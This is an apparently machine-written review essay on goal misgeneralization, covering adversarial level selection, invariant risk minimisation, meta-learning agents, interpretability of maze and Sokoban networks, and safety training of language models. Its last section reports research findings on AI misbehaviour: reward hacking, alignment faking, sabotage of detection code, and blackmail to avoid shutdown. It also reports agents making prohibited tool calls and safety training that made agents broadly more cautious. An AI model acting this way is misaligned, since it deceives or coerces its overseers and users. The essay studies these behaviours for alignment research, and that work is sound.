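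Suppose a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Because training is never perfect, we assume it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 shows that if α ≤ ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and falls short on R there by more than βC.

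For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01) and the tolerance is 2% (ε = 0.02). The proxy-pursuer loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the rest, so its average shortfall in training is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance for near-optimal. Now suppose that 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C = 0.8. The policy loses more than 0.8 in each of those levels, so its average shortfall is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the best possible average is 0.95 in both settings, this policy scores at least 0.94 in training and less than 0.23 in deployment.

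Raising the share of distinguishing levels to 2.5% would rule this policy out, because it would then lose more than 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 in training. A policy that pursues the proxy in only some distinguishing levels could remain. If 10% of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy in a fifth of them still loses at most 0.02. A trainer therefore has to consider each kind of distinguishing situation separately, since including many levels of one kind doesn't make up for having few of another.

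The theorem proves only that an acceptable proxy-pursuing policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which policies gradient descent reaches most easily.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to stop drawing levels from a fixed distribution. The regret of a policy in a level is the gap between the best possible return and what the policy earns:

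G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

During training, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels that gives the current policy the highest average regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. The aim is a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret (minimax regret). If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. Levels that made up 1% of the original distribution can then make up most of the training.

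The adversary has to maximise regret, because looking for low returns would lead it to levels where no policy can do well. In a maze where a wall encloses the cheese, every policy scores 0, so the regret is 0 and the agent has nothing to learn. In an open maze where the best possible return is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.1, the regret is 0.8. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also showed that an agent trained to maximise its worst-case return can still learn the proxy when some levels allow only low returns.

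According to Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible also earns a return on R within ε of the best possible in deployment. With the numbers above, such a policy falls short by at most 0.02, compared with more than 0.72 for the proxy-pursuer. The bound no longer depends on the share of distinguishing levels in the original distribution.

The policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its worst-case regret, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in could play every level optimally. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in deployment.

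This guarantee depends on several strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to generate every level that might occur in deployment, and must find the ones with the highest regret. If it falls short of the maximum, the bound loosens in proportion. The agent must observe the level fully, or the bound must allow for regret that no policy could avoid. The reward must be correct even in the unusual levels the adversary seeks out. In the societies example, the trainer would need a reliable measure of happiness for any society the adversary could invent.

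Ruthenis had told his critic that complete diversity and zero loss would identify R. Theorem 2 is a similar, precise result, but it concerns what the agent does, not what it represents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that zero regret is possible by constructing a policy that joins the best policies for each level. That policy is a library of rules with context detection, and it satisfies the theorem without containing a general procedure. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that the agent serves the intended objective, and only within the levels the adversary can search.

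### What happened in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They first used domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution. The table shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels the agents needed to generalise correctly.

| Environment | Target objective | Proxy objective | Share needed with plain randomisation |
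|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents earned high returns in non-distinguishing levels and pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish environment. The 2% that Langosco and colleagues found sufficient in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

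The team then tried two adversaries. One stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high, and replaces them when it samples levels with higher estimated regret. The other also edits stored levels to create similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

Both adversaries usually selected distinguishing levels far more often than chance. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of the adversarial training produced agents that generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, and some versions needed fewer. The best results came from giving the level-editing adversary exact regret values. This version was robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels the team tested, down to one in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels to start with, it could succeed only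 if the team allowed edits that created some.

Researchers can calculate exact regret only in simple environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did so for mazes, using an algorithm that solved each one. Their practical alternative estimates regret by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. This underestimates regret if the agent has never played the level well. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9, but the agent averages 0.3 and its highest return so far is 0.35. The true regret is 0.6, but the estimate is 0.05. The adversary would instead choose a level where the agent averages 0.6 and once earned 0.7 by luck, because the estimate there is 0.1.

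Keys and chests is prone to this problem because its distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return there by chance. When regret was estimated, the adversary that edits levels did worse than plain randomisation. The practical method is therefore weakest where the agent's proxy goal keeps it from discovering the higher return available.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that existing approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels. They proposed a new one, which outperformed the others, and combined it with a level generator that gets more frequent feedback. The combination had its greatest advantage in large environments. They aimed to improve performance in unseen levels, so the result doesn't directly show that the method would prevent goal misgeneralization.

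*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by "learnability" instead of estimated regret, favouring those the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. But if an agent's proxy makes it fail every time in a certain kind of level, that kind of level will look unlearnable and the trainer will pass over it. An agent that sometimes hits a misplaced coin by accident would be easier to correct, because the trainer could still select those levels.

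Adversarial training is the closest experimental counterpart to Ruthenis's stream of unfamiliar societies, because the adversary keeps presenting levels where the agent's current behaviour fails. But the adversary selects for failure more than novelty, so it may return to an old level many times if the agent still does badly in it, and it has no incentive to choose a new level that the agent already handles well.

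### How many contexts are needed?

The share α measures how often distinguishing levels occur, but not how many different kinds a learner needs. Mathematicians have a partial answer for classification, based on invariant risk minimisation, the method that avoided the colour shortcut on the handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced it. The training data comes in groups called environments, each collected under different conditions. The method looks for a way of representing the input, Φ, such that a single classifier β on top of it is the best possible one in every environment. In practice, it minimises the average over environments of

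L_e(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β L_e(Φ, β)‖²

Here L_e is the loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇_β L_e measures how changing the classifier would alter the loss in that environment, so the penalty is zero when no small change would lower the loss.

In the digits experiment, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. A classifier based on colour should therefore give odds of 9 to 1 in the first source and 4 to 1 in the second, so no single one is best in both. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in each source, so odds of 3 to 1 are right in both and the penalty does not discourage using shape.

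This works only if the misleading correlation changes between environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) met this condition by varying the correlation's strength across sets of training text. Treating each of the 100,000 CoinRun levels as a separate environment would not help, because the coin is at the right-hand end in all of them.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments the method needs. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while d_e spurious features have a relation to the label that changes between environments. If the input is a linear function of these features, the method recovers the right predictor when the number of environments E exceeds d_e. If E ≤ d_e and the environments differ independently, the optimal solution to the training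 problem relies on spurious features and has a lower training loss than the right predictor, so better optimisation does not help.

For example, suppose two spurious clues have the same amount of noise. In the first environment, they point towards the correct label with strengths 3 and 1, and in the second with strengths 1 and 2. Neither clue is stable, but the first plus twice the second has a strength of 5 in both environments (3 + 2 and 1 + 4), so this combination looks invariant. In a third environment, where the clues have strengths −1 and −1, the combination has a strength of −3 and points towards the wrong label. The only combination with the same strength in all three environments gives both clues a weight of zero, so it takes three environments to rule out two clues.

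By this count, a learner would need 21 suitably different societies to rule out 20 spurious customs, far fewer than the roughly one million possible combinations of 20 yes-or-no customs. But the count assumes that effects are linear and that the training method compares the societies, which ordinary training does not do.

Fewer environments can be enough in special cases. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an example in which the method trains on two environments with different values of a quantity and extrapolates to every other value. A robust alternative works only between the two training values. But finding an invariant predictor doesn't guarantee success. In a simple setting in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the method selects an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments than another one would.

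The count no longer works when the input depends on the features in a nonlinear way. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs resembling the training environments, and also uses the spurious features on all other inputs, as an ordinarily trained predictor would. On the training data, it behaves almost identically to the right predictor, and with many spurious features, telling the two apart would take an exponentially large sample. In a sufficiently different environment where the spurious correlations reverse, the constructed predictor gets almost every answer wrong.

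Their proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores nearly perfectly, but not that gradient descent would find it. Still, it rules out any general guarantee that a certain number of contexts is enough. They identify only one safe case, where the training environments roughly cover all possible environments, and ordinary training should do just as well there.

Even the linear result depends on knowing how many spurious features there are. Shah and colleagues see this as the core difficulty with diverse training, because developers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. They imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The user usually met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant could have learned to book restaurants instead of finding out where she wanted to meet. Training it on thousands more users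 from the same period would add many cuisines and cities to the data, but none of those users would be trying to avoid COVID-19.

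## What do trained agents do in a new environment, and by what mechanism?

An agent that meets something its developers did not foresee has to work out what to do. Some researchers have trained agents for this by rewarding them for adapting quickly to each of many tasks. Others have examined the internals of trained agents to see how they choose their actions. In both kinds of research, an agent that receives its goal as an input, or that observes its rewards, may derive new means of reaching the goal, but it doesn't need to infer the goal from its own heuristics.

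### Learning with fixed weights

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn new ones at runtime. The agent is usually a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from one step to the next and can use it to store what the agent has tried. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes slow learning, in which training changes the weights, from fast adaptation, in which only the internal state changes.

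Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave their network four inputs at each step: the current state, its last action, the reward for that action, and a signal marking the end of an episode. The network kept its internal state across several episodes of the same task and reset it when the task changed. Training maximised the total reward over these episodes, which made early exploration worthwhile. In one task, the agent searches a maze for a target, gains 1 point for reaching it and loses 0.04 per step. If the first search takes 50 steps, the agent scores 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that remembers the route might need only 10 steps in the next episode and score 0.6, while one without memory would probably score about −1 again.

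Duan and colleagues also used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several levers, called arms, that each give a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected 83.5 rewards on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. They then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it did as well as the index. The network could therefore implement a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found. This supports Turner's complaint that training may never produce a design even if that design would score well.

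In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a similar network on two-armed bandits for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each. They froze its weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. It did better than two standard algorithms but worse than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from its inputs, its performance fell to chance.

We would expect that result if training had taught the agent to infer at runtime what is being scored, which is one of the four possible outcomes of varied training. But the test can't distinguish this outcome from the others, because reward is the only evidence in a bandit problem about which arm is better. Without reward, any agent would have to guess, whatever its internal design.

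The learned procedure is also specific to the family of tasks the agent trained on. Suppose that in every training bandit, one arm pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the first pull pays out, the chance that this arm is better rises from 50% to 90%. If the two probabilities are instead independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance rises only to 67%. An agent trained on the first family should therefore commit to an arm sooner, and it would often commit too soon on the second. Wang and colleagues found that the learned procedures generalised to related families only to some extent.

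### Agents that receive their goal as an input

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, coloured objects and other players. A program generates the landscape and the goals. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow one, or see an opponent". The agent receives its goal and a first-person view, and it earns a reward for every step in which the goal is met. It never observes that reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

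The agent trained on about 700,000 games, none of which were among the test tasks. The final agent earned some reward in every test task except those that were impossible even for a person. This is a low bar, since one rewarded step is enough. On tasks the researchers wrote by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, it averaged 585 rewarded steps out of 900.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. It pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and kept rearranging them until it reached a correct arrangement after about 50 seconds, then stopped. In another task, the target was on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with one of its gadgets, and walked up it. Stooke and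 colleagues say the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or it may throw things around when it has no better option. The second explanation requires only a stored heuristic that works in many situations.

The agent's failures also suggest that it relied on regularities in its training. It walked into a chasm and could not get out, and the training worlds had contained no inescapable places. It also failed at tasks that needed several ramps. Training it for another 100 million steps on individual hand-written tasks, which took about 30 minutes of computing, raised the reward by 340% on average. This training changed the weights, so the improvement isn't evidence that the agent derives its behaviour at runtime.

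Each training episode had a single goal. In a test of 500 simple tasks, the researchers changed the goal partway through the episode. The agent did almost as well with its memory intact as when they cleared it at the change, so what it had worked out under the old goal barely hindered it. It appears to treat the goal as a setting that someone else controls.

The researchers also recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes while acting) over 30,000 episodes and grouped similar ones. From an activation's group alone, they could tell with at least 80% accuracy whether the agent was in a rewarding state, although its inputs never included the reward. The network had learned to compare the scene with its instructions. The researchers did not edit these activations, so the analysis doesn't show how the agent used them.

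Variety alone did not produce these abilities. Stooke and colleagues continually removed training tasks that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. Without this filtering, the agent's score at the tenth percentile of test tasks fell by about 65%. Early in training, they also rewarded agents for achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged exploration. New agents trained with neither method learned no meaningful policy. This fits the warning from Ruthenis's critic that learning may not accumulate if the contexts differ too much. In these comparisons, the team varied how it selected and rewarded tasks, but not how many games were available.

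### Finding hidden rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules to XLand that could be hidden from the agent. For example, a new object might replace two others when they come close together. During training, the agent, AdA, had one to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts. Its inputs included its goal and its last reward.

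On 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution, further attempts improved AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. In one hand-written task, combining the wrong pair of objects made them disappear. AdA tried various pairs at first and then fetched the right pair more and more efficiently. On 30 hand-written tasks, it generally improved at least as quickly as human players. Their absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported lag.

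The team also varied the number of training tasks. One pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games to make 200 million tasks, and the other combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make 25 billion. AdA scored higher on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and the difference was greater for a larger network. The team suspects that large networks overfit a small pool more easily, which agrees with Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that wider networks memorise more. The task totals overstate the difference in variety, since the larger pool had 125 times as many tasks but only about 10 times as many games and 12.5 times as many worlds.

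The choice of tasks also matters. Training on tasks with high estimated regret gave much better results than drawing tasks uniformly, as adversarial selection did for the agents in the previous section. AdA also gained less from a larger network when it trained on a pool of tasks with simpler environments than on an equally large pool with more complex ones.

AdA failed at a task people could do, which required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in XLand. Agents trained with up to six attempts per task also stopped improving after 13 attempts. Agents that the Adaptive Agents Team trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for longer, so the agent's way of learning depended on how much time it had to learn during training.

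These results are strong evidence for a heuristic generator. The rule is hidden, so the agent's fixed weights can't encode in advance which pair of objects to combine. But AdA always receives its goal and observes its reward, so it derives only the means of reaching that goal.

Later systems have changed how an agent identifies its task. Soufi Enavati (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, describes one that infers the task from states and rewards, without a record of the agent's actions. It adapted faster than earlier methods on a standard set of robot tasks, but it still needs to observe rewards. *Vintix II* (2026) develops the Decision Pretrained Transformer, which learns from demonstrations relabelled with optimal actions, so it can imitate those actions in training instead of having to discover them through reward.

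*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a harder test of generality. A language model is trained on games including Minesweeper and Blackjack to maximise its total reward over several attempts at each game. It is then tested on other games, including Mastermind and mazes. A policy for Minesweeper is useless in Mastermind, so the model must learn the new game by playing it. The model could do well by learning to find out how each game works, without identifying what its strategies for earlier games had in common.

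### Several goals in one maze network

A network that receives neither a goal nor a reward at runtime is a better place to look for an objective of its own. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, whose only input is an image of the maze. The agent had trained with cheese in the 5 by 5 region at the top right, and it often went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Turner, one of the main developers of shard theory, supervised the project.

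The team collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner diverged at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, using only the distance from the cheese to the corner and two measures of how far the cheese was from the square where the paths diverged. The model made about 38% fewer errors than always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

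The straight-line distance to the cheese predicted the agent's choice even after the team accounted for the length of the path. An agent with one fixed goal could also go to different places in different mazes, if it weighed the value of the cheese against the length of the walk. But straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an efficient planner, since walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away. The effect makes more sense if seeing the cheese nearby activates a tendency to approach it, as shard theory would suggest. The pattern was mostly the same in more than a dozen networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes.

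Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. In 11 of them, activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, the team replaced their activations with ones from another maze. The network's preferred action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese, with some effect from other features of the maze.

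The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising one of 32,768 activations to 5.5. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. This intervention worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

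In a related experiment, the team subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activations in that maze, the agent became much less likely to approach the cheese. Adding the difference instead had no effect. A similar edit made the agent more likely to head for the corner, and the two edits could be combined without interfering with each other.

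The network seems to have two tendencies that share the machinery for finding a route, with visual cues influencing which one prevails. The machinery can accept some new destinations without retraining, which is part of what Ruthenis expects of general-purpose search, but it can't accept all of them. The experiments did not show the network combining its two tendencies into a broader goal.

### How a Sokoban agent plans

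In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Players can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network with about 1.3 million weights on 900,000 levels. The network saw only the board, and the training algorithm was model-free, meaning that it contained no model of the game and no planning procedure.

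To look for plans, the team used probes, which are simple models that predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted which way a box would move from each square. It was over 90% accurate up to about 50 steps ahead. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also edited the activations and watched what the agent did. If h is the list of activations at a square, p is the list of the probe's weights for a direction, and α is the output they wanted from the probe, the new activations were

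h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) max(0, α − h·p)

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's output to at least α, so it does nothing if the output is already that high. The agent then pushed the box in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the other attempts would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. A probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but editing the activations it read had much less effect (7.1% and 20.7%).

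The agent's plan improved when it had more time to compute. Six extra steps of computation at the start of a level, before the agent could move, raised the success rate by 4.7%. The agent had also learned to gain time by walking in circles, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than during other steps. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compared complete plans and chose the one with the highest predicted value. They had low confidence in this negative result because the network might evaluate plans in a form their probes missed.

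Around the same time, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found similar evidence of plans by editing activations in simple hand-made Sokoban levels. In a version of *Pac-Man*, the agent again seemed to build connected paths step by step, but they found little sign of the agent's direction of approach, a concept they had probed for in Sokoban, and the plans had no fixed horizon. Training in a different game therefore led to a different way of representing plans.

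Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later explained much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They labelled the network's 96 channels by inspecting them and found 59 that represent paths, such as one that is active wherever a box will move right. Clearing the stored contents of these 59 channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

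The network builds its paths with small sets of weights that each act on neighbouring squares. Some mark the first step of a path next to a box or a target. Others extend the path by one square, forwards from the box or backwards from the target, until the two parts meet. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can develop. When two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as planning in both directions with a form of backtracking. This process is closer to search than what the earlier study found, although the network appears to select paths by their activation strength, not by comparing predicted scores.

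The researchers used this explanation to make a prediction about unfamiliar levels. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger boards, long paths tended to fade. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. They also found the same kinds of weights in four other networks that had trained separately.

This complicates the choice between shallow heuristics and a general procedure. Each set of weights works like a shallow heuristic, for instance by continuing a line to the right without representing what the line is for. Together, though, the sets produce routes for levels the network has never seen. A researcher might conclude that the network had only heuristics or that it had a planner, depending on whether they examined the sets one at a time or measured only performance. Training could also have improved such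 a system gradually, since extending a path by even one square may help. It therefore avoids the problem Ruthenis saw with a search that is useless until it is complete.

### Must a capable agent have a world-model?

The weights that extend paths represent part of what each action does, which makes them a partial world-model of Sokoban. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have such knowledge. Let ψ be a goal, s₀ the starting state, π the agent's policy and τ the resulting sequence of states and actions. The agent must satisfy

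P(τ achieves ψ | π, s₀) ≥ (1 − δ) max_π′ P(τ achieves ψ | π′, s₀)

for every goal in the range. The number δ is the shortfall we allow. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it with a probability of at least 0.72. The theorem gives a method for recovering the effects of actions, with bounded error, from the agent's responses to different goals.

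For example, suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to infer that number from an agent's choices. The agent can go left, which succeeds if the door opens at most six times in ten pulls, or right, which succeeds if it opens more than six times. Going left succeeds with probability 0.35 and going right with probability 0.65, so a competent agent goes right. If we change six to seven, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38, and the agent goes left. From this switch, we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. An agent with δ = 0.1 would have to make the same choices, because the worse option falls more than 10% short of the better one in both cases.

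The original theorem assumes that the agent acts deterministically and observes the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and also shows that less general agents must contain a world model. This makes the result more relevant to agents like those in XLand, which have only a first-person view. The result still requires nearly optimal performance, which the XLand experiments did not establish.

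The theorem is about agents that are given goals, and it doesn't explain where goals come from, so an agent can have a world-model without having compiled an objective. Two agents with opposite goals could have the same model of the lever. The method also treats the agent as a black box, so it can't distinguish an agent that consults a model from one that has stored the right response to every question. Even a complete model of the environment might leave out the agent's own heuristics. To compile its values, an agent would need to represent what those heuristics do and infer what they are for, and Dalcy doubted that training would produce this step.

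### Which of the four outcomes fits?

The table matches these agents to the four things varied training might build. The matches are approximate because none of the experiments was designed to test for all four.

| Agent | Information about its goal at runtime | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit agents (Duan and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | Reward | Inference at runtime of whatever is being scored |
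| XLand agent (Stooke and colleagues) | A description of the goal | Heuristics and a generator, with the goal supplied from outside |
| AdA (Adaptive Agents Team) | A description of the goal, and reward | Heuristics and a generator, with the goal supplied from outside |
| Maze network (Mini and colleagues) | Only what the image contains | Heuristics that share a limited generator |
| Sokoban network (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Only what the board contains | A generator with one objective, encoded in the weights |

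None of these agents seems to rely only on stored rules and a way to detect which context it is in, although stored rules may explain some of what the XLand agent did. The Sokoban network behaves most like an agent with a compiled objective, since it derives routes to the same goal in every level. But every training level rewarded the same thing and showed the targets on the board, so there were no separate goals to merge and gradient descent could build the goal directly into the weights.

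None of these studies observed an agent inferring the purpose of its own heuristics, and none was designed to detect it. The maze network comes closest to a test. It learned to approach both the cheese and the corner, and training rewarded both tendencies because they led to cheese. If the network had worked out what the second tendency was for, it would have ignored the corner whenever the cheese was somewhere else, but it often went to the corner. This doesn't contradict Ruthenis's hypothesis, which requires varied training, because the cheese was in the same region of every training maze. The XLand agents did have varied training, but they received their goal at the start of every task, so they had nothing to gain from working it out.

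## Does varied training carry good behaviour into new situations in language models?

Developers can explain to a language model in words what its rules are for, which nobody did for the agents in mazes. Ruthenis's learner has to infer the purpose of its first society's norms, but a trainer could train a language model on a book about them. Comparisons between training on reasons and training on examples of good conduct are therefore the nearest available test of whether knowing what its rules are for helps a model. They don't test value compilation itself, because the model is given the purpose instead of working it out.

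### How developers train for good behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then combine several methods to shape its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example conversations in which an assistant behaves well. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a fixed check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

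Developers also write down principles for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Another model can use these principles to score or rewrite answers, or the developer can train the model on documents that discuss them. Much reinforcement learning now takes place in environments where the model uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files or send email. Developers call a model that works this way an agent.

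For a language model, a new context may be a new subject, a new set of tools, or a change from talking to acting.

### From chat to tools

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the change from talking to acting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt, about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding environments that came from Anthropic's real training and were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

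It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. After the team gave it ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned in agentic ones. We would expect this if the model had a library of rules and chose among them by detecting the context, and safety training had changed only the rules for conversation.

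More varied safety training was one of three remedies that worked. The others were preventing the cheating and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. A model told this still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't appear, so how a behaviour spreads depends partly on how the training presents it.

The success of varied training doesn't establish that the model acquired a general procedure. If the wider mixture contains prompts like those in the agentic tests, the tests are no longer out of distribution, and the model could pass them by learning a few more rules. The team also created the problem deliberately, by describing the tricks and choosing environments where they worked.

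Anthropic found a similar gap in a model it had released. In a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools. They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, and that in this case it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a different name, so some of its good behaviour depended on a superficial cue.

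Kutasov and colleagues then varied the safety training without changing what the users asked. The original prompts covered many topics but mostly had very brief background instructions or none. They added longer and more varied instructions, along with descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request. The model then improved faster on agentic tests, an effect they describe as small but significant. None of these training environments required the model to act on its own, so the result is better evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar context than it would be if the training had included agentic tasks.

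Other studies of tool use have found mixed results. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models that refused a request in text-only chat committed violations when given the same request with tools. Sometimes a model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway. By contrast, *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes a defence that transfers well. The researchers set up several defences using 55 file-system tasks and tested them in eight other settings, including a database and an online shop. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time, depending on the agent. One existing defence lowered this to 15.9% to 33.6%, and the researchers' own defence did better in nearly every setting. Their training used a single family of tools, so this kind of transfer did not require a variety of tools.

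Good behaviour also has to survive later training for other purposes. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained tool-using agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and found that the safety largely persisted. But across all his training schemes, safer agents were less helpful, and a linear fit between the two explained 77% of the variance. Training for both at once gave a result on the same line, although the data included responses that were both safe and helpful. This looks more like general caution than an understanding of what the safety rules were for, since an agent that understood their purpose should often be able to find a safe way to help.

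### Examples of conduct or reasons for it

Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training data on three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The team generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant resisted. In one dataset, the assistant simply behaved well. In another, it also discussed its ethics and values. The team had added instructions to do so when generating those responses, then removed the instructions before training.

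In another dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with the constitution. This dataset contained no honeypots for the assistant.

| Additional training data | Tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, assistant also explains its values | About 29 million | About 3% |
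| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The assistant did the right thing in every honeypot response, so the drop from 15% to 3% did not come from adding examples of correct conduct. The advice data worked as well as the largest honeypot dataset with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, and the resulting model also did best on a broader set of alignment tests. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This resembles Ruthenis's contrast between a learner who knows one society's norms and one who knows what norms are for.

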